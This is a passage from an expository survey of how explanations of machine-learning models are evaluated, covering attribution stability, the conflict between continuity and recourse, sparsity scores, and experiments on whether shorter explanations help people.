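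SmoothGrad does better than the gradient when explanations are judged by their average error over a neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that SmoothGrad, with enough samples, gives the same weights as a version of LIME that fits a linear model to the outputs for the noisy copies. Those weights have the smallest squared error of any linear explanation over that neighbourhood. For couple A and noise of 0.1, the typical error is about 0.04 with SmoothGrad's weights and 0.08 with the gradient's, if each linear model also gets its best constant. So the smoothed explanation is worse for changes of a few hundred dollars and better on average for random changes of around $10,000, though not for every change of that size, as the $9,000 raise shows. Whether smoothing has made an explanation less faithful depends on which changes the reader cares about.

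### Are stable explanations free if the model is robust?

Tan and Tian's encouraging result for robust models needs careful interpretation, because a model can be robust in more than one way. Suppose a model's output never changes by more than M per unit of change in the input, including when some features are missing. Khan and colleagues prove that, with d features, the SHAP explanation then changes by at most 2√d × M per unit. For the lender, M is 1 and d is 2, so the limit is about 2.8, and the Shapley values in the table are well within it. Khan and colleagues also extend the result to models that are this smooth for most, but not all, pairs of nearby inputs.

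This guarantee does not cover gradients. The lender's output never changes by more than the incomes do, but its slope still jumps from one income to the other. For the gradient to be stable, the slope must change slowly, which means the curvature must be low. Dombrowski and colleagues found that curvature also matters for manipulation. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) show in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that, for a single-layer network, the possible change in the gradient is proportional to the curvature of the activation function and to the square of the size of the weights.

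The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, in which the developer trains it on inputs with small changes chosen to cause the most errors. Bhusal and colleagues found that this made gradient maps sparser and more stable under random noise. But relative output stability, where lower is better, worsened from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Some of this may come from the score itself, since it divides by the change in the network's output, which adversarial training tends to make smaller. The training more clearly reduced accuracy, which fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and from 96.3% to 70.8% on a subset of ImageNet. The improvements in the maps involve no additional loss of accuracy only if the developer has already decided to use adversarial training for other reasons.

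There is also evidence that robust predictions and robust explanations do not always occur together. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, trained networks with increasing emphasis on resisting attacks, and accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 35%. They also used the method of Dombrowski and colleagues to try to steer the explanations towards chosen targets. With greater emphasis on resisting attacks, the remaining distance from the target nearly doubled, which suggests that the explanations became more robust too.

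But the distance before the attack had also nearly doubled. The attack closed about 40% of that distance for the ordinary network and 38% for the most robust one, so most of the apparent improvement existed before the attack. Chen and colleagues made a similar observation, then added a training term that penalised changes in the explanation under random noise. This made the explanations easier to manipulate, while accuracy under attack stayed about the same. An explanation can therefore be steadier under random noise but more vulnerable to an attacker.

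### When recourse rules out stability

The problems so far have been with particular methods, but Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some models, no attribution method can both be stable and give people useful directions for changing a decision.

They define both conditions fairly permissively. An attribution method is *continuous* if its explanation w(x) has no jumps, meaning that w(x′) gets arbitrarily close to w(x) as x′ approaches x. This is weaker than the requirements behind most stability scores, because it doesn't limit how fast the explanation may change. A method is *recourse sensitive* if its attributions point in a direction that would help the person affected. Suppose she can move her input by a distance of at most δ and will be satisfied with a benefit of at least τ. If some input y within her reach gives her that benefit, w(x) must be a positive multiple of y − x for one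 such y. The vector can have any positive length and point in any direction that works. If no such y exists, the attribution can be anything.

Fokkema and colleagues show that for any measure of benefit that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both conditions. The result requires only mild assumptions, for instance that not everyone is already satisfied.

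A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Fokkema and colleagues illustrate their work with a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast. Let x be the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person, and let the contrast score be f(x) = x². A user wants to raise the score by at least 0.5 and can change x by at most 1.

Moving left means darkening the background. The best the user can do in that direction is x − 1, which changes the score by (x − 1)² − x² = 1 − 2x. This is at least 0.5 whenever x is 0.25 or less. Similarly, moving right is good enough whenever x is −0.25 or more. So only darkening works below −0.25, where the attribution must be negative, and only lightening works above 0.25, where it must be positive. A continuous attribution would therefore have to be zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25. But both directions work everywhere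 in that interval, so zero is not allowed there, and no continuous attribution can satisfy the condition.

SmoothGrad gives 2x for this model, however much noise it uses. That is a helpful direction except at x = 0, where the person is exactly as bright as the background. There the explanation is zero, even though any large enough change would help. Fokkema and colleagues also tested LIME, SHAP and gradient methods on real pictures. For one rejected photo, every method produced a flat map, and following it would not have changed the score.

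Fokkema and colleagues argue that when a method's attributions jump instead of passing through zero, the jump matters even if almost nobody is exactly at that point, because every user near it can find someone similar with a very different explanation. Continuity does not help these users much. At x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, SmoothGrad's attributions are −0.02 and 0.02. A stability score would rate them as almost identical, but one user learns that she should darken the background and the other that she should lighten it.

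The theorem does not apply to every model. A linear model such as the bank's has no conflict when an applicant wants to be accepted, because the same direction helps everyone. More generally, these decisions create no conflict if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The nearest accepted input is then unique and moves smoothly with x. Fokkema and colleagues expect a conflict in most models that are more complicated, including decision trees, neural networks and even linear models with one squared term. Where the two conditions conflict, they would keep recourse, because recourse is the purpose of the explanation.

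They also suggest changing the form of the explanation. It could list every direction that works, so that users near the middle learn they can go either way. Or it could use a more abstract feature, such as contrast itself. "Increase the contrast" is good advice on both sides of zero, just as "raise the higher of your two incomes" is correct for both couples. This wording stays the same because it describes the rule the model follows, but users have to work out what it means in their own case.

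### Can a narrower requirement work?

One way to keep stability as a criterion is to count only input changes that leave the model's behaviour the same, which is the idea behind the relative stability scores of Agarwal and colleagues. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same behaviour. The two couples get the same decision and the same output, so a filter based on either would still count the gradient's correct flip as instability. Relative output stability gives the gradient an even worse score, as it does whenever a correct explanation changes and the output does not.

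Comparing the model's internal activations is better in principle but not simple. A network could compute the higher income as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). Between couple A and couple B, the second term goes from 0.01 to 0. This is a negligible absolute change in one activation, even though it switches which income the output depends on. A relative measure would count it as a 100% change, but it would do the same for an unimportant unit that went from 0.01 to 0.

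The natural solution is to treat behaviour as the same when the output responds to each feature in the same way. The couples then no longer count against the gradient. But the score now checks whether an explanation changes only when the model's responses change, which is a test of faithfulness. It can still catch methods whose explanations vary for reasons unrelated to the model, such as random sampling in LIME, but it gives no reason to prefer a smoother explanation to an accurate one.

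Another reply is to accept the instability and report it as a fact about the model. Ghorbani and colleagues take this view of their own attacks, writing that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. That is useful to a developer, but a doctor who sees one map for one picture cannot tell that an invisible change would have produced a different one, so somebody has to measure the instability and show it to her. The lender can do this easily by telling couple A that the first partner's income decided the matter by a margin of $1,000. Instability is much harder to summarise for a picture with thousands of pixels. Reporting it also does not stop an attacker, because the map of a manipulated picture may be accurate for that picture and still lead the doctor to look in the wrong place. This is a good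 reason to accept some smoothing where manipulation is a realistic threat.

The most convincing reply is to require stability only where the task needs it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this point themselves, with the example of a classifier that relies partly on the object in a picture and partly on background noise that matters in only some pictures. Someone debugging the classifier probably wants the explanation to show the noise, but someone who wants to learn about the objects does not, and may need an explanation that is even more stable than the model.

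Ye and Farnia divide the tasks in much the same way, although they study stability under retraining. They trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and found that SmoothGrad's maps for the same picture agreed better across networks than plain gradients did. This helps a researcher who uses a network to find which part of the retina shows signs of anaemia, because the finding should not depend on the choice of training pictures, but it can be a disadvantage for an engineer who wants to know why one particular network made a mistake.

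*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar standard to measures of faithfulness, using the example of notices that tell people why a lender turned them down. It argues that the choice of measure needs to be justified by what the notice explains, the rules on what the lender must disclose, and the purpose of the disclosure. Stability needs the same kind of justification. Wanting to treat similar applicants alike could be one, but it would not justify giving couple B a reason that is true only of couple A.

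## What do sparsity scores measure, and what do sparse explanations leave out?

Unlike a stability score, which compares two explanations, a sparsity score can be computed from one. The usual argument for sparsity is that people can take in only so much information at once. In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 publications with a score for explanation size, the third-highest number among their groups of metrics. But the common formulas can give different answers about which of two explanations is sparser, and most do not measure whether the omitted features mattered to the model.

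### Four scores for the same explanation

Let w be an attribution vector with N entries, and let pᵢ be feature i's share of the total weight, ignoring signs: pᵢ = |wᵢ| / Σ|wⱼ|. Four common scores are:

Count = number of entries that are not zero

L1/L2 ratio = Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²)

Gini index = 1 − 2 × Σ pₖ × (N − k + ½) / N, with the shares in order from smallest (k = 1) to largest (k = N)

Entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where a share of zero adds nothing

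The L1/L2 ratio rises from 1 when one feature has all the weight to √N when all features have equal weight. Between the same two cases, entropy rises from 0 to ln N, while the Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, falls from 1 − 1/N to 0. A sparse explanation therefore has a high Gini index but low values on the other scores. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) includes the count, the ratio and the Gini index, but inverts the ratio so that it rises with sparsity. Chen and colleagues' survey of explanation properties attributes the entropy score to Bhatt and colleagues.

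Here are the scores for two invented explanations:

| | (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 4 | 5 |
| L1/L2 ratio | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| Gini index | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.17 | 0.22 |

The first Gini index is calculated by sorting the shares from smallest to largest (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) and multiplying them by 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. The products add up to 0.26, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.48.

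The first explanation is sparser by the count, but the second is much sparser by the other three scores. The count treats a weight of 0.01 the same as a weight of 0.96, and Hurley and Rickard consider it unsuitable for most practical purposes for that reason. Noise makes this worse, since random sampling can turn a true zero into a tiny non-zero number. A common remedy is to count only weights above a threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.05 gives counts of 4 and 1, which reverses the order, while a threshold of 0.005 gives 4 and 5 again. Still, the plain count is the right score for someone who has to read a list of every feature with a non-zero weight.

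Hurley and Rickard tested 15 measures of sparsity against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. Most of the criteria carry over easily to explanations. For example, moving weight from a large entry to a smaller one should reduce sparsity, and doubling every entry should not change it. Two are more doubtful. The first, "Babies", requires sparsity to increase when entries of zero are added. If we add five irrelevant features to the first explanation above, its Gini index rises from 0.48 to 0.74, although the reader still has the same four features to consider. The second, "Cloning", requires sparsity to stay the same when a second copy of the vector is placed beside the first. The Gini index stays at 0.48, but the reader now has eight features to consider. Hurley and Rickard call cloning arguable for some applications. The cloning criterion makes no difference when two methods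 explain the same inputs, but it makes Gini values from different datasets hard to compare.

A feature's units can also change a sparsity score. In the bank's linear model, the gradient is (0.5, −1, 2, −1), with a Gini index of 0.25. If the bank recorded income and debt in dollars instead of thousands, their gradient entries would shrink by a factor of 1,000, and the Gini index would rise to 0.58. The explanation would look much sparser, even though the model's output and the SHAP values would stay the same for every applicant.

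### Three sources of sparsity

An explanation may show weight on only one of eleven features because the model uses only that feature, because the explanation method concentrates the weight on it, or because the display hides the other ten. The feature count is 1 and the Gini index is 0.91 in all three cases, but the reader misses different information in each.

If the model uses only one feature, a short explanation can be complete, but the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features may still assign some of the prediction to other features.

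Methods differ in how much they concentrate the weight, even for the same model and input. For the lender who looks only at the higher of two incomes, couple A's gradient is (1, 0) and their Shapley values are (0.51, 0.50). The gradient is sparser only because the two methods measure different things. LIME concentrates the weight deliberately. As Chen and colleagues write its objective, LIME minimises

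error + λ × complexity

where the error measures how badly the explanation predicts the model's outputs near the input, the complexity can be the number of non-zero weights, and λ sets the price of each one.

A display can make any explanation sparse by showing only, for example, the five largest attributions. The program still has the others, so a reader can ask for them. By contrast, when LIME limits the number of features, it gives no weight to the ones it omits.

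An evaluation that mixes up these sources credits the wrong one for a sparse explanation. If a developer limits LIME to five features and compares it with SHAP on a model with 30, LIME will probably use fewer features, but only because of the limit she set. Showing only SHAP's top five features would produce a tie. If she also retrains the model between the two tests, she cannot tell whether a better score comes from the method or from the new model. A fair comparison of methods keeps the model and inputs fixed and scores the attributions before any are removed for display.

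### Training a model to have sparse attributions

Some researchers produce sparser explanations by changing the model. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies adversarial training that allows changes of up to ε in every feature. In a one-layer network, such as logistic regression, the damage from the worst change to a feature is proportional to ε times the size of the feature's weight. A large weight therefore helps only if the feature is a good enough predictor. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, this training tends to shrink the weights of features whose association with the correct label is weaker than ε. Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to a feature with zero weight, so sparse weights lead to sparse explanations in these networks.

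They tested the idea on three image datasets with deep networks and on two tabular datasets with logistic regression. For comparison, they trained models with L1 regularisation, a standard penalty on the total size of the weights. The table shows how much each kind of training raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients and lowered accuracy, relative to ordinary training.

| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 | Accuracy lost |
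|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (edible or not) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (spam or not) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

Adversarial training produced clear gains on the images, where L1 regularisation achieved little. On the two tabular datasets, the two methods produced about equal gains, and on Spambase L1 regularisation reduced accuracy less. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by far less than the ten points that Bhusal and colleagues found, but the adversary here could change each pixel by only one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

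Chalasani and colleagues report the gain in the Gini index, since the index can be high before any special training. The mushroom data have 22 categorical features, which the model receives as about 120 yes-or-no columns. For each mushroom, 22 of these columns contain a 1 and the rest contain a 0. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives the columns containing a 0 an attribution of zero, whatever the model does. Even if the other 22 had exactly equal attributions, the Gini index would be about 0.82.

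Several features that mattered to the ordinary mushroom model had almost no effect on the adversarially trained one. The sparser explanation can therefore be correct, but only about the adversarially trained model. Similarly, a bank that retrained its model this way could not use the new model's explanations for decisions it had made with the old one.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, reward sparse attributions directly. Apart from a constant factor, their networks minimise

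prediction error − λ × Gini index of the average attributions

Each average is the mean absolute attribution over the training data. The attributions come from expected gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that draws its baselines from the data. Erion and colleagues prefer the Gini index to an L1 penalty because the L1 penalty depends on the total weight, not on how concentrated it is. For example, one weight of 1 has an L1 penalty of 1, while ten weights of 0.05 have a penalty of only 0.5, although they are less sparse.

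They used a health survey of 13,000 patients, with 35 features, to predict who would still be alive after ten years. They trained each network on only 100 patients, used another 100 to choose the settings and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 200 random samples. The networks with the Gini term made more accurate predictions than those with L1 and other penalties, and their attributions were sparser. The sparsity result is partly circular, because they measured sparsity with the same index that training had rewarded. Dembinsky and colleagues warn about this circularity in other kinds of explanation. The gain in accuracy is independent evidence that relying on fewer features helps a network learn from little data, but it doesn't show whether the sparser explanations help readers, because no one read them. A sparse model may still be useful, since a hospital could use it with fewer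 laboratory tests.

Individual explanations can also be sparse when their average is not. The gradient is (1, 0) for couple A and (0, 1) for couple B, so each is as sparse as possible. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a Gini index of 0. Erion and colleagues' training term would therefore not reward these explanations, even though each couple needs to read about only one income.

### The cost of leaving features out

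If the model really uses many features, a sparse explanation has to omit some of them. Consider a linear model with eleven features, one with a weight of 0.5 and ten with a weight of 0.05. All the inputs are 1, so the output is 0.5 + 10 × 0.05 = 1. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are the same as the weights. Suppose a program shows only the largest ones and breaks ties at random:

| Features shown | Share of output covered | Gini index | Chance of seeing a particular small feature |
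|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.91 | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.86 | 20% |
| 6 | 75% | 0.73 | 50% |
| 11 | 100% | 0.41 | 100% |

The explanation that covers only half the output has the best Gini index. If one of the ten small features is gender, that explanation omits it, even though a small weight can decide the outcome. If the bank's cutoff is 0.98, this applicant gets the loan, but an otherwise identical applicant with a 0 for gender scores 0.95 and does not.

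Some tests of faithfulness would barely detect the problem. Suppose LIME switches each feature on or off with equal probability and gives every altered copy the same weight. The large feature then accounts for 91% of the variance in the model's outputs, because variance depends on the squares of the weights, and squaring makes the small weights even smaller relative to the large one. Omitting a small feature adds 0.000625 to the mean squared error, while omitting the large one adds 0.0625. If λ is below 0.000625, LIME's best explanation contains all eleven features. If λ is between the two numbers, it contains only the large feature, and if λ is above 0.0625, it contains none.

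An explanation that assigns zero to every feature has a perfect count. The other three scores are undefined for it, because they would require dividing by zero, but a method that gave all the weight to one randomly chosen feature would get the best possible value on each of them. For reasons like these, Dembinsky and colleagues put faithfulness first and consider brevity only after it, although they allow that some uses may call for a different order.

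One way to prevent empty explanations is to base the score partly on the model's output. Chen and colleagues describe "effective complexity", the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the expected error in the output below a chosen tolerance. In the eleven-feature example, the effective complexity is eight when hidden features are set to zero and the tolerance is 0.2. A method cannot improve this score just by setting the attributions of important features to zero. But the explanation still leaves out three features with small effects, and gender could be one of them.

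Another partial solution is to add a line for the remainder, such as "ten other features: 0.5". This shows the reader that half the output comes from unlisted features, but not which ones. The total can also mislead when the signs differ. If five of the ten small weights were −0.05, the remainder would be zero, even though each feature affected the output as much as before.

### When omission is harmless

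Leaving features out does little harm if the reader will act only on the features in the list. Chen and colleagues give the examples of a patient who wants to reduce a heart risk and an applicant who wants a loan. Both need a list without false positives, meaning that changing any listed feature changes the output, and both may prefer a short list. In the eleven-feature model, an applicant who needs to raise the output by 0.1 can raise the large feature by 0.2 or a small one by 2. She loses nothing if the list omits the small features, unless the large one is something she can't change, such as her age. The short list then leaves out every feature she could change.

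Leaving features out of an explanation defeats its purpose when the reader draws a conclusion from a feature's absence. An auditor who sees no mention of gender may clear the model, and an engineer who sees no mention of a faulty sensor may look for the fault elsewhere. Chen and colleagues suggest that people vetting a risk model for medicine or criminal justice may need a fuller explanation and may be willing to spend time on it. If the auditor knows in advance which features are forbidden, the program can always show their attributions, however small, and keep the rest of the list short. Otherwise, she needs the whole list or a model that uses fewer features.

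## Do people do better with shorter explanations?

Leaving features out of an explanation is only worthwhile if the shorter version helps its reader. Many researchers assume it does. For example, Dembinsky and colleagues write in their review that smaller explanations are generally easier to understand and more plausible. Experiments with people support part of this claim. Longer explanations usually take longer to use, but they don't always lead to worse answers. An experiment with 796 people found no sign that the number of bars in an attribution chart made a difference.

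### What working memory does and does not limit

The usual argument for short explanations comes from research on working memory, the small store of information that a person can keep in mind. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller observed that people can immediately recall about seven chunks. They can also tell apart about six or seven categories, but according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Miller was cautious about whether the match was more than a coincidence. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the limit lower, at three to five meaningful items for young adults. What counts as one item depends on the person. For example, a loan officer may think of debt and income as a single item, their ratio.

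*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper on explaining predictions from tabular data by showing typical examples, calls for an equivalent of Miller's number for such explanations. It proposes finding one by testing how an explanation's size affects people's performance and response time. But Miller's number is about information that people have to remember, whereas they can keep looking at a bar chart while they use it.

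When people can look at something again, they memorise little of it. In copying experiments, participants reproduce a display they can check as often as they like. *Regulating Memory Use* reports that they take in far fewer items per look than their memory could hold. *Persistent resampling of external information despite 25 repetitions* explains this mainly as a way to save effort. Someone reading a chart with ten bars can also look back at it, so a memory limit of four or seven items does not imply a limit of four or seven bars. More bars mean more looking, which should make people slower but not necessarily less accurate.

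People are also limited in how many variables they can relate at once, even when all of them are on display. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) asked people to interpret graphs of interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of the others. Speed and accuracy fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and accuracy on five-way interactions was no better than chance. Participants had to consider all the variables together and could not split the problem into steps. Attributions that add up to the output, such as SHAP values, are easier because a reader can add one bar at a time to a running total.

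Memory matters again when some information is not on the screen. Zhang and Wang (2009), in *An Exploration of the Relations between External Representations and Working Memory*, gave people a number-comparison task that combined displayed and remembered information. When the two did not match well, the display made performance worse. This could affect a loan officer who compares the chart in front of her with one she saw that morning, or who has to predict the model's next decision without a chart.

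### Longer rules take longer to use

Two experiments by overlapping teams tested the effect of longer explanations, but they used rules instead of attributions. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, told participants that a machine-learning system had studied the food preferences of aliens. Each line of an explanation linked conditions, such as the weather or the day of the week, to the foods the alien would want. A parallel version linked symptoms to drugs. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, and chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

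Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed responses from the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. Participants saw the conditions, the rules and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Of the 452, 161 took part in the experiment on length, which used rules of 2, 6 or 10 lines.

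*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) added two tasks. In one, participants chose a suitable food or drug themselves, which is a kind of forward simulation. In the other, they judged whether changing one condition would change the answer. The team recruited 900 people and analysed data from 367, including 128 in the experiment on length, which used rules of 2, 5 or 10 lines.

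The table gives the estimated effect of going from 2 lines to 10, based on the average effect per line in each experiment.

| Experiment | Extra time | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues, recipes | 30 seconds | 1.3 points worse out of 10 |
| Narayanan and colleagues, medicine | 26 seconds | 1.5 points worse out of 10 |
| Lage and colleagues, recipes | 8 seconds | 0.4 points harder on a scale of 1 to 5 |
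| Lage and colleagues, medicine | 9 seconds | 0.4 points harder on a scale of 1 to 5 |

People took more time with longer rules and liked them less in all four cases, although the 8-second difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Each extra line added about three times as much time in the first study as in the second, so designers can't assume a fixed number of seconds per line. The ratings may partly reflect how participants were paid. Lage and colleagues point out that people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour if they finish faster, so they have a reason to dislike slow tasks.

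New concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did. A rule could define a concept such as "windy" in one line and use the word in later lines. In the second study, each new concept added about 6 seconds, so going from one to five added about 24 seconds, more than eight extra lines did. People also took 8 to 15 seconds longer when concepts were named than when their full meaning was written out wherever it was needed, although both teams had expected names to be quicker. By analogy, a chart with three unfamiliar features might be slower to read than one with six familiar ones, but neither study tested this.

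The effect on accuracy is less clear. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any change to the rules. Narayanan and colleagues describe their effects on accuracy as small, but in the medical version, accuracy fell significantly as the rules got longer. If they used logistic regression, as they say, eight more lines would lower accuracy by about two percentage points, which is too little to be significant with 73 people answering 12 questions each. The reported p-value fits a linear regression much better, and the drop would then be large, about 14 points. In the same version, adding new concepts raised accuracy, perhaps because the harder rules made people concentrate.

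Both designs made it hard to detect an effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so a careful participant would take longer on a harder question. The researchers also excluded people who made mistakes in the practice questions, which removed many of the people long rules were most likely to confuse. In the second study, they excluded almost three in five participants.

### A model with two features or eight

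*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested numerical weights in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, whose weights are the same as its gradient attributions. Some had a model with two features, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Others had a model with the same two weights and six more. Half of each group saw the weights, and the other half had a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test apartments.

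In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing the predictions, unsurprisingly, since they had only two multiplications to do. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results.

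Guessing the predictions better did not lead people to follow them more closely. This was a missed opportunity, because the model was more accurate than the participants on typical apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared people who saw the two weights with people who had the eight-feature black box, and found no significant difference in how far their estimates were from the model's. A third experiment, with 1,000 people, asked for an estimate before and after seeing the prediction, and calculated the weight of advice:

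Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first estimates $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000, the weight is 0.5. The two groups also did not differ significantly on this measure.

However, that comparison changes both the number of features and whether people can see the weights, so the two effects could cancel out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues later ran an unplanned analysis comparing people who saw eight weights with the other three groups together. In each of the first two experiments, the people who saw eight weights made estimates that were further from the model's predictions and less accurate. Finding the same pattern in two separate samples makes chance a less likely explanation. For readers who see the weights, a list of eight may well be worse than a list of two.

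A short list of features did not help people catch the model's mistakes. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not, and the number of features had no strong effect. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people made their own estimates before they knew about the model. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and warned some of them that the apartment was unusual. Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the price if they had not been warned, but made no significant difference if they had.

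Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people and distracted them from the odd apartment. If so, even two numbers were enough to overload and distract them, so cutting a list from eight features to two would not solve the problem. A warning about unusual inputs would help more.

### One bar or nineteen

The most direct test with attributions is by Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. One model in each pair was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. Participants had to say which would be more accurate on new listings. The new listings came from New York, so the New York model was always the right answer.

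For each pair, participants saw both models' predictions for one listing, the errors in those predictions, and a bar chart of each model's most important features. Everyone made ten comparisons, one for each odd number of bars from 1 to 19. One group saw SHAP values, and two others saw the weights of a linear model, either ridge or lasso. A fourth group saw a placebo, with bars of random length.

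Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of bars affected how often people answered correctly. They estimated its effect on the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. How much this rules out depends on whether the estimate is per extra bar or per standard deviation in the number of bars. If it is per bar, going from 1 bar to 19 could still change a 50% success rate to anything between 37% and 75%. If it is per standard deviation, the range is only about 48% to 55%.

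The placebo group shows a more basic problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%. One dataset had 19 numerical features, and the other had eight more, most of them categorical.

| Chart | Numerical data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP values | 52.6 | 69.5 |

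With the mixed data, people who saw random bars did better than people who saw the real weights of a linear model. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, although the instructions warned against relying on it. That strategy would have given the right answer in six out of ten examples with the mixed data and five out of ten with the numerical data, very close to the placebo group's results. If participants were ignoring the bars, showing fewer of them would have made no difference.

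Some pairs of models also differed so little in accuracy that participants had almost no difference to detect. With the numerical data, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440 for accuracy on the New York listings. The gap was largest for the models explained with SHAP on the mixed data (0.648 and 0.286), and people also chose best there. So the experiment is reasonable evidence that trimming the chart does not help with this task, but weak evidence about tasks that people can only do by reading the attributions.

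### How many changes should a counterfactual explanation suggest?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The bank could tell its rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had owed $3,000 less. It could instead suggest two smaller changes, $1,000 less debt and one more year in her job. Researchers call the version with fewer changes sparser and usually prefer it.

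Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 methods for producing counterfactual explanations and found little evidence for preferring those with fewer changes. Most researchers justify the preference by intuition, sometimes with a brief reference to working memory. Few specify how many changes to allow, and the proposals range from one or two up to between 8 and 30. Only 21% of the methods had been tested with users. The general studies that showed benefits from counterfactual explanations all used a single change, so they don't show whether two or five would be better or worse.

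The first direct tests that Keane and colleagues found were studies published in 2020 by Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm, who varied the number of changes in explanations and asked people to rate them. People rated two or three changes much higher than one, possibly because two modest changes can seem more achievable than one large one, as in the loan example. But people may rate an explanation highly without being able to act on it. Keane and colleagues still recommend a low number of changes as a standard for comparing methods, because it is a demanding one, but they expect the best number for people to vary with the kind of data.

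### Why the results differ

The disagreement arises partly because some studies measure speed and others measure accuracy. When an explanation stays on the screen and readers aren't in a hurry, they can handle extra length by taking more time. An experimenter who measures only accuracy will miss this delay. It may still matter a great deal to a compliance officer with 200 files to check, and under a deadline it could lead to mistakes.

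Another part comes from the difference between a simple model and a shortened explanation. The two weights in the apartment experiments described the whole model, but the top two attributions for a complicated model would not. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) show in *Incremental XAI* how much harm oversimplifying can do. They explained a complicated model of house prices to 160 people, using sets of weights for the same four features. The simplest explanation used the same set for all houses. Another used one set for small houses and a second for large ones. A third gave the set for small houses and the corrections needed for large ones. A fourth, LIME, gave a new set for each house.

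Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment tried to predict the model's output, first from memory and then with the explanation in view. From memory, people who had learned the single set took about 47 seconds per house, compared with 56 seconds for those with two separate sets or LIME, but they made much larger errors. Their average error was $270,000 from memory, compared with $173,000 for the other three groups, and $145,000 with the explanation in view, compared with $66,000. The houses had an average price of about $590,000. The single set was easy to learn but described the model poorly. People who had learned one set with corrections were as fast as those with the single set and about as accurate as those with two. However, each explanation listed the same four features, so this experiment concerns how much people have to learn overall, not the number of bars in a chart.

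The four groups in that experiment did not differ significantly in how helpful they found their explanations, even though one group's errors were more than twice as large. Confidence is also a poor guide to how well an explanation works. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two weights were slightly more confident in the model than people with the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

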